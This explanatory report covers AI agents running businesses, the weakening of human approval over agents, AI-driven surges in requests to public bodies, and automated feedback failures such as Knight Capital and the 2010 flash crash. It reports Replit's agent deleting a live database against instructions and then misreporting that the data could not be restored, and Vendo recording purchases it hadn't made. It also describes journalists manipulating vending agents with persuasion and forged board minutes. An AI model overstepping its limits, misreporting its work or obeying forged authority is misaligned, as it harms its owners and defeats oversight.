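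The agent made other mistakes besides selling metal cubes below cost. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. One of them soon pointed this out, and the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

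Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those cost the shop the full price. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius.

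One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to instruct the agent to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which made it slower. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy.

The agents still depended on people. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve every purchase. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The business achieved its better results while people were catching some of the worst decisions before they took effect.

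### The same shop at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of the system. Joanna Stern, who ran the test, described it in an article that To Vima republished. The older model, which the newsroom tried first, followed its rules while a handful of people used it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After one spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, the model declared a day of free goods. After another cited an invented company rule, it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

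In Stern's account, this loss happened under the older system, though Gardhouse and colleagues attribute it to the improved one. The improved version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, arrived a week later and at first refused such requests. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the document, accepted it and made everything free again.

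The journalists were trying to break the system, and Anthropic told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. Ordinary customers would be less inventive, but a shop that gives goods to anyone with a plausible document would soon attract people as inventive as the journalists. The long chats may also have contributed, since Anthropic and Andon Labs think the agent lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew.

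People at the Journal first had to approve the agent's orders, but it was later allowed to spend up to $80 per purchase without approval, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. It started with a balance of $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Thirteen purchases at the limit would have exceeded that balance, so the limit did little to cap total spending. Requiring approval for every purchase would not have stopped the giveaways either, because the agent could change its prices without asking anyone.

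### Larger shops in 2026

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run Anthropic's vending machine much better than the agent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Some earlier weaknesses had also lessened. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested another purchasing agent, Vendo, it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

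Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, with worse results. In Stockholm it put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays an Associated Press report on the café's first weeks. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed, apparently because it had lost its record of earlier orders. The café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's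 revenue.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude agent called Luna, opened with $100,000. About five months later it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

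Luna repeatedly warned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts and recommended dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so a person was still in the loop (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*), although newspapers announced in August that Luna had fired the employee. Luna had written a policy on lateness but then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

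Faster decisions would do little for either shop, because both need more customers and an agent that can reorder napkins overnight doesn't attract them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The shops lost their money over weeks. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that ran for 45 minutes. Its software was an ordinary program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed what happened. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the error developed as follows:

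1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's whole order.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
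4. In late July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the setting switched on and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

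Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring screen also didn't display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

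While the orders continued, Knight's technicians tried to find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the technicians had stopped all the servers before looking for the cause, Knight would have given up some business but ended the losses.

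In an earlier accident, in October 2011, Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A modern agent might have prevented the disaster by reading the 97 emails and comparing the code on all eight servers. It would have needed instructions to look for such faults, and either the authority to halt trading or someone who would respond immediately. With the wrong permissions, it could also have made the same bad repair faster than the technicians did.

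### A coding agent and a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but according to Lemkin, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

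Lemkin's loss was tiny compared with Knight's, but both had relied on safeguards that could not stop the software. Knight's limit was not connected to its orders, and Lemkin's agent could ignore his instruction. Lemkin had an earlier copy of his data, whereas Knight had traded with other firms and had to sell or buy back the shares at a loss. If Lemkin had believed the agent, though, he might have treated a reversible error as permanent. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence of what it has done or whether anyone can undo it.

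Software changes are among the first decisions firms delegate to agents because they are usually easy to reverse. But an agent with permission to change code may also have permission to delete data, which a backup of the code can't restore.

### How a supporting tool becomes a deciding one

Few firms start by letting an agent move money without approval. Saxena describes how firms gave transaction and payment agents that power in stages. At first the agents flagged anomalies and made recommendations, and a person acted on them. Because the agents proved reliable, firms relaxed the confirmation steps, then raised the limits on what agents could do alone and connected them to more systems. Each change seemed reasonable compared with the previous arrangement, and Saxena writes that "no one made the decision at all." The firms still supervised the agents as if they were the cautious pilot projects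 of 18 months earlier.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day and relaxes its rules in this way:

| Rule | Payments a person approves each day |
|---|---|
| The agent recommends and a clerk pays | 1,000 |
| The agent pays known suppliers up to $500 | 400 |
| The limit rises to $5,000 | 50 |
| The agent may also pay new suppliers | 10 |

The last change a manager approves reduces the number of payments to check by 40. The total reduction from the original arrangement is 990 payments, which nobody has had to approve in one step.

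The good record that justifies each change can also be misleading. While clerks approve every payment, they correct some of the agent's mistakes, so the process looks more reliable than the agent is. Even if the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 small payments, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 990 unsupervised payments a day would include about three wrong ones. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle large payments or new suppliers, where fraud may be more likely.

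Saxena's account is based on conversations with banks and payment networks and gives no figures for how often this happens. Her employer, the Responsible AI Institute, also promotes a risk-classification tool as the remedy. Joshi and colleagues call the pattern "authority creep" and describe it as a dominant failure in practice, but they rely on Saxena's article, so they add no independent evidence. The Journal's shop is one documented example of an operator loosening approval, though it was an experiment and the loosening took weeks rather than 18 months.

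Existing rules may not require a bank to look at the whole change. Joshi and colleagues point out that US regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI. Banks remain responsible for these systems, but each has to decide for itself when an agent has gained enough authority to need a new review.

A supplier can change an agent's behaviour by updating the underlying model, without any decision by the firm that uses it. The agent's limits and permissions stay the same, even though the record that justified them is the old model's. Saxena says the firms that handle this best assume any outside service can change without notice.

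### Whether competition forces firms to drop the checks

Petersson told Fortune that the danger for established companies comes from new ones "that basically have no humans in them at all". If such firms can charge less, others will have to copy them or close. He thinks agents could replace a vending-machine company now, a retailer like Walmart in perhaps two years, and a health-care company in perhaps five. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent designed to run whole companies.

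His own shops don't yet support it. A café can't undercut the one next door if its agent costs more to run than the café earns. Costs may fall, and better models may attract more customers, but so far the companies under the least pressure to make a profit have gone furthest in removing people.

A firm gains from dropping a check only if the check costs more than the errors it catches:

cost of one check > share of actions in which it catches an error × cost of each error

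If checking a payment costs $2 and a missed error costs $500, the check is worth keeping as long as it catches at least one error per 250 payments. A competitor that drops it too early will spend less on staff but more overall, which gives the firm that keeps checking a competitive advantage.

The result changes if somebody else bears most of the loss. If customers lose $450 from each error and the firm loses only $50, the firm saves money by dropping the check unless it catches at least one error in 25. Customers might leave, but only if they notice the error and have somewhere better to go. Competition therefore does less to prevent wrongly refused loans than to stop a shop from ordering too many gloves. Knight paid for most of its own mistake, but its trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse deals.

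In some markets, approval by a person is too slow. A broker that sends a thousand orders a second cannot have an employee confirm each one, but it can have software compare outgoing orders with incoming ones and stop trading at a fixed loss. In tests of a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, an automatic rule check took less than ten milliseconds, which would be too slow for the fastest traders but hardly noticeable in purchasing or customer service. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's code installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight had several days to do this, and competition did not require it to skip the check.

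Firms can also reverse their decisions. Starbucks scrapped an AI stock-counting tool after introducing it nationwide, according to Stanciuc's *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (2026). The tool was not an agent, however, and a company that size can afford a failed experiment more easily than a small company can.

Competition is most likely to push firms into a bad choice when errors are rare and very large. Suppose dropping a check saves a firm a little money every month but brings a 2% chance each year of a loss that ruins it. The firm has an 82% chance of going ten years without that loss (0.98^10). If it does, its rivals will see lower costs and no accidents, and a manager who keeps the check will find it hard to justify to investors.

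## How citizens' agents increase the demands on public bodies

A public body usually has to answer everyone who writes to it, whereas a firm can stop serving a difficult customer. The people who write to public bodies can now use AI too. When the city tells the café owner to bring her tables in by ten, she can object, and an officer has to read her objection and reply. Finding the rule and writing the letter used to take her a couple of evenings. A chatbot can draft the letter in a few minutes, but the officer needs as long as before to answer it, or longer if the draft is full of mistakes.

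### The burdens an agent removes

Administrative burden is the learning, effort and stress a citizen faces when dealing with a public body. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs, following a 2015 paper by Moynihan, Herd and Harvey. They list what an agent could do about each.

| Burden | What it means for the café owner | What an agent could do |
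|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that she may object and which rule applies | Explain the rules in plain language, compare them with her situation, and look for rights she hasn't used |
| Compliance | Writing the objection, attaching the plan and meeting the deadline | Draft the text, fill in forms, collect documents and track dates |
| Psychological | Explaining the case to every new officer and waiting without news | Remember the case, check its progress and make follow-up calls |

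A simple model from economics predicts how many more people will write. A person applies if:

chance of success × value of success > cost of applying

Suppose an extra hour each evening would be worth €400 to the café owner over the summer, and her objection has a 30% chance of success. Writing it would take eight hours, which she values at €20 each. She can expect to gain €120 at a cost of €160, so she accepts the condition. If a chatbot cuts the work to one hour, the cost falls to €20 and she objects. An objection is now worthwhile for her if its chance of success is above 5%, rather than 40%. More people with good cases will therefore object, and so will many with poor ones.

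Few people make this calculation, and stigma or confusion can keep people from claiming even large amounts. But Schmitz and colleagues note that the model often describes whole populations well. Demand also rose when earlier technology made requests easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%.

Agents may also raise the left-hand side of the inequality by making an application more complete or more persuasive. Some people write only because the software suggests it. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British charity mySociety, gives the example of a chatbot that asks, "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?" Companies also have a reason to encourage claims. Claims management firms have long sent standard letters for large numbers of people, for instance over delayed flights, and kept a share of the money.

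A report by the think tank New America calls AI a "demand machine" for this reason, according to Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a ‘demand machine’ for governments, report warns*. Mai-Ling Garcia, who co-wrote the report, compares AI to the washing machine, which might have reduced housework but led people to buy more clothes.

### Eighty-four surges

Schmitz and colleagues call the result "agentic flooding", which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents, so the term covers software with much less autonomy than the agents that run shops or licensing offices.

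To look for cases, they searched 12 countries and the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to public consultations. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. Models then gathered and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and Schmitz decided which to keep. Each case had to meet three criteria:

1. AI could plausibly make this particular service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
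2. Official statements or actions, or another high-quality source, showed a matching change in demand. A rise in the number of requests was not enough by itself.
3. The government or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Under 4% of the candidates, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and the other 26 rely on outside sources alone. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for ten, and benefits for nine. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and 42 cases had both changes. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

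In 87% of the cases, AI helped by making text easier to produce. People still found the right office, uploaded the letter and followed it up themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. They add that this could partly be because officials don't notice them. An officer may recognise a chatbot's letter by its invented court rulings, but a correctly completed online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

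Schmitz and colleagues state that their study does not show that AI caused any of the surges. Demand also depends on the economy, new laws and other factors, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Only 25 of the 84 cases have any figures over time. The data therefore can't support the statement by Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, that demand in most of the 84 cases was roughly flat until 2022 and then rose.

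Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not causing the surges, officials and experts in many countries and services would all have had to make the same mistake independently. This is reasonable evidence that AI contributes to some surges, but the mistakes would not have to be independent. Officials read the same news about AI, and an office with a growing backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own errors. However, the study probably misses many cases, because it counts only those in which somebody publicly blamed AI.

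The selection also relied heavily on software. Schmitz followed the reviewing model's recommendation in 98% of 2,210 cases, usually to discard the candidate. The model may have been accurate, or he may have trusted it too readily. The team did not compare the model's performance with human researchers' performance, although Schmitz checked every case that entered the dataset.

### Figures from ombudsmen, regulators and courts

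The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office believes that AI tools are partly responsible because they suggest the Ombudsman to people who ask for help with the EU administration. Such suggestions can increase complaints even when people write the complaints themselves. The office opened 492 inquiries, up only 19% from 415, because most complaints concerned matters outside its mandate, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*.

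Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rose from 555 to 2,725 in the same year. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, the supervisor links the rise to AI and other automated tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible.

In the UK, letters to public bodies may have grown more in length than in number. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in the year to spring 2026, only 5% above the previous peak. An association of local government lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and that the longest it knows of had about 200 pages. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), published by 凤凰网, reports these figures in a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting on what British officials call "AI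 clog". It also quotes a caseworker for a member of parliament who thinks that about half of the office's incoming emails involve AI. The lawyers' tenfold figure and the caseworker's estimate are impressions from their work, not counts.

The seven social courts in the German state of Hesse received 20,330 new cases in 2025, up from 17,067 in 2024, and 46% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the official report, mainly attributes the increase to a weak economy and rising living costs, and expects welfare reforms to add to it. The report blames AI for longer submissions that often fail to explain what the claimant wants. The 2025 total is high only compared with recent years, since the same courts received 23,289 cases in 2016, before claimants could use chatbots to write their submissions.

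The president of the social court in Duisburg writes in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much of the evidence points to AI as a major cause of the jump in urgent cases in late 2025. But claimants rarely say that they used AI, and the social court in Gelsenkirchen acknowledges in its *Pressemappe 2026* that its estimates rest on judges' experience. Judges there suspect AI in a considerable share of submissions about basic income support, especially from people without a lawyer, and their estimates vary with the area of law. When members of parliament asked about Germany's other courts, the federal government (Bundesregierung) replied that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written submissions.

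### What a surge does to a queue

A modest rise in requests can cause a very large rise in waiting. Suppose an office can close 100 cases a week and receives 90. Even with this spare capacity, a queue sometimes forms, because several cases may arrive at once and some take longer than others. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes one desk, random arrivals and random handling times. It gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion as:

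average time = 1 / (cases the office can close per week − cases that arrive per week)

For this office, that is 1 / (100 − 90) = 0.1 weeks, or half a working day. The number of open cases follows from Little's law.

| Cases arriving per week | Average time per case | Cases open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 weeks | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 weeks | 999 |
| 106 | Keeps rising | About 320 more each year |

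If arrivals rise by 10%, from 90 to 99 a week, the average time becomes ten times as long. If they rise by 18%, to about 106, the office receives roughly six more cases each week than it can close. The backlog then keeps growing by about 320 cases a year unless something else changes. A new case waits a little over three weeks after one year and 16 weeks after five.

Longer letters can overload the office even if the number of letters stays the same. Suppose reading the letter takes up 5% of the work on a case, and every letter becomes ten times as long. If officers read every page, the average case takes 45% more work, and the office can close only 69 cases a week, so it falls behind even with the original 90. Limiting how many requests each person may send would not solve this.

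Waiting a year to respond to the surge makes the backlog much harder to clear. If the office then hires enough people to close 110 cases a week while 106 arrive, the backlog of 320 will shrink by only about four cases a week and take more than a year and a half to clear.

Real courts have not fallen behind this quickly, partly because they can work faster. The Hessian courts closed 8% more cases in 2025 with the same number of judges' posts, and their backlog grew by only 2%. In Detmold, new cases rose by 11%, but the court still closed more cases than it received and reduced its backlog by 1.4%, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. These courts had some spare capacity when the surge began. The Hessian courts had been receiving fewer cases for years and had used the time to work through old ones.

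That capacity may not be enough for 2026. If cases kept arriving in Hesse at the first-quarter rate, the courts would receive about 24,550 in a year. If they closed the same number as in 2025, their backlog would grow by 4,700 cases, or 18%.

### How public bodies respond

Governments have responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures such as advice on using it. Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can prevent most services from being overwhelmed. But they worry that the quickest measures make services harder for everyone to use, especially people who already struggle with them.

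| Response | How quickly it can start | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Quickly, if the law allows them | People with little money, however strong their case |
| Limits on requests per person | Quickly, if the office can tell people apart | People with several genuine problems |
| Word limits and fixed forms | Quickly | People whose situation doesn't fit the form |
| Identity checks | Quickly where a digital identity system exists, otherwise slowly | People without the right documents or devices |
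| More staff | After the office finds money and trains people | Nobody directly |
| AI in processing | Fairly quickly for single steps, more slowly for decisions | People whose unusual cases the software misreads |
| Payment without an application | Often after years of work on laws and records | People whose records are missing or wrong |

A fee discourages weak claims. In the café owner's case, a €20 fee would raise the minimum chance of success that makes applying worthwhile from 5% to 10%. But someone who doesn't have €20 this week can't apply even with a 90% chance. Australia has considered reintroducing fees for information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. In Germany, most benefit claimants can sue in the social courts free of charge, and the president of Hesse's higher social court wants the state to reconsider this. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications.

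Other restrictions can be more precise. The Netherlands had a surge of objections to property tax valuations, many filed through firms that earned fees from such cases. A reform stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain requests, but homeowners kept their right to object. In Japan, officials blocked submissions to a public consultation from particular internet addresses. Such blocks are easy to introduce, but they can exclude innocent people who share those addresses.

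Some obstacles also stop working as AI improves. Image puzzles no longer reliably keep software off a website, and a complicated form may be easier for a person with an agent than for a person without one. If so, a form meant to discourage automated requests would mostly discourage people who fill it in by hand.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information rights in the UK, chose to rely on existing rules. Its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, tells public authorities that a request isn't invalid just because AI wrote it or because it cites a law wrongly. Staff should politely correct the mistake and, if the request is unclear, ask what the person wants. If answering would exceed the legal cost limit, they must help the person narrow the request.

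Authorities may still refuse some requests as vexatious or repeated. The guidance mentions people who use AI to ask for much the same information again or to disrupt an office's work, and groups that send many related requests as a campaign. It also offers a website notice asking people to check AI drafts and keep them short. According to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), the guidance adds no legal requirements. That made it quick to issue, but staff still have to read each request before they can clarify or refuse it. In July the ICO followed with advice for requesters, which mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) describes.

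Hiring more staff does not restrict anyone's access, but caseworkers in Britain face the higher workload without extra budget, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. Governments have introduced AI tools more often than they have hired staff, doing so in 21 of the 84 cases. Most of these tools handle one step, such as detecting forged medical certificates in Brazil. Wiltshire Council in England is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, so software would handle much of the correspondence on both sides.

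The slowest reforms can remove the need for people to apply for benefits and for officers to read their applications. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggests that governments could pay some benefits automatically to everyone whose records show that they qualify. This works best for simple entitlements such as a fixed payment per child. It would not have protected the people in the Robodebt example, because their official records showed annual earnings and the rules depended on fortnightly earnings.

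Public bodies can also arrange for one answer to serve many people. If an authority publishes its reply to an information request, the next person may find the answer without asking. mySociety, a charity, runs the website WhatDoTheyKnow on this principle. When an office still can't deal with everything, mySociety wants it to be open about how it sets priorities. The ICO gives priority to information complaints that would benefit the public, and the British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly by lottery among applications above a certain score. mySociety is most worried about processes in which one side can win only if another loses, as in many planning disputes. If each side uses AI to send more objections, both do more work and the number of letters no longer indicates how strongly people feel.

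### Unclaimed rights and wasted time

A surge in applications may consist of people claiming what the law already entitles them to. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern states ration demand through processes that are difficult to use, often deliberately so. When a chatbot removes the difficulty, the government has to pay for more of what it promised. Suppose 70% of the people entitled to a benefit claim it. If everyone else started to claim the same amount, the cost would rise by 43%. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's welfare department bases its budgets on past take-up. A government that budgets this way might process every application on time and still have to find more money or reduce the benefit.

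People disagree about why challenges to decisions by Germany's jobcentres, which pay basic income support, have surged. From January to July 2026, objections rose by 31% compared with a year earlier, lawsuits by 19%, and applications for urgent court protection by 125%. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes these figures from organisations that support claimants, which point to hardship and harsher decisions. The president of the Federal Social Court instead attributes the growth in urgent cases to AI and warns that it could bring the courts to a standstill, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026).

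Both explanations could be right, because their effects multiply. If harsher decisions gave 50% more people a reason to go to court, and AI raised the share who did so by 50%, applications would rise by 125% (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Without AI, many of these people would have had no help. Sell describes a shortage of specialist lawyers, who receive only €42 from the state for advising a poor client.

Success rates could help distinguish useful claims from pointless ones. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections to jobcentre decisions led to at least a partial correction, as did about a third of lawsuits. About half of the successful objections succeeded because of the office's own errors or omissions. These results mostly predate the surge of 2026, so the newer claims may be weaker. But if 30% of objections succeeded before the surge and there are now 31% more objections,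 the number of corrected decisions still rises as long as the success rate stays above 23%.

Claimants' results look worse in court judgments, which cover only some lawsuits. In Hesse, judges decided only 22% of the suits in 2025. Claimants fully won 10% of those and partly won another 6%. The other suits ended in ways that include settlements and concessions by the authority, so judgments alone don't show how often people gained something by suing.

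The additional complaints to the European Ombudsman look much less useful, since most complaints concerned matters the office cannot investigate. Some disputes may exist only because of AI. The Belgian Pensions Ombudsman reports that people now complain when the pension service's answer differs from their chatbot's, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*.

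A letter with false arguments can still contain a valid claim. The German judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts have to examine AI-written arguments carefully even when parts of them are false. It proposes an online service to help people put their case to the court. In ntv's *Sags doch einfach!* ("Just say it!", 2026), Jens Blüggel, president of the higher social court in North Rhine-Westphalia, likewise asks for simple applications and more dialogue. A claimant who writes "My rent is due on Friday and the jobcentre has stopped my payments" may help the judge more than one who sends 40 pages of case law.

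When someone sends a long or hopeless letter, other people bear most of the delay. In the model office, if 96 cases arrive each week instead of 95, the average time per case rises from 0.2 to 0.25 weeks. That adds about two working hours to each of the other 95 cases, or nearly five working weeks in total. The sender of the extra letter notices only the wait for their own reply. Urgent court applications can delay others even more because judges deal with them first. In Hesse, urgent applications rose from 15% of new cases in 2025 to 23% in early 2026, while people with ordinary lawsuits were already waiting 20.7 months on average.

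## What happens when fast systems respond to one another

An extra lawsuit delays other people's cases, but courts work slowly enough for somebody to notice the backlog growing. When software acts on both sides, a reply can arrive in a fraction of a second and immediately trigger another action. Each system's output becomes the other's input, which engineers call feedback. Feedback can make a small disturbance grow large even when every system works as its designers intended.

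A harmless case occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers each asking more than a million dollars for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if someone ordered it. The two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, and the higher one peaked at about $23.7 million.

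The growth depends on the gain, which is how much larger or smaller a disturbance becomes each time it goes round the loop:

size after *n* rounds = original size × gain^*n*

If the gain is 0.5, a disturbance halves each round and soon disappears. If it is 1.1, a price change of 0.1% grows to more than 10% after 49 rounds. That takes seven weeks at one round a day and about five seconds at ten rounds a second. Speed leaves people less time to notice the problem and intervene, though it doesn't make the gain larger. In real markets the gain also changes between rounds, for example when a falling price attracts buyers.

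### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight Capital's losses began with a mistake inside one firm, but the US flash crash two years earlier happened without a broken program. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their official report.

Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

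| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass more than 27,000 contracts among themselves but add only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
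| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilises and then begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at prices that reflect what buyers and sellers think they are worth |

The mutual fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy. But the high-frequency traders were mostly selling to one another, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program aims to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass another 50,000 among themselves in that same minute, the target rises to 9,000.

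The fund had made a sale of similar size before, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. That time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

Other traders spread the fall to the stock market through trades that normally keep prices in the two markets consistent. They bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares, or funds that held the same shares, to profit from the difference. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) described widespread disruption within minutes and concluded that there was no single culprit.

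A second crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong and how much the firm might lose. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but many of these firms normally stood ready to buy, and when they withdrew at the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

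The exchange's pause worked better than the firms' pauses because it stopped all E-Mini trading at once. During those five seconds, no program could react to another's latest sale, and more buyers came forward. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices recovered, so its selling alone can't explain the crash. Before the price reached its lowest point, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by investors of its kind.

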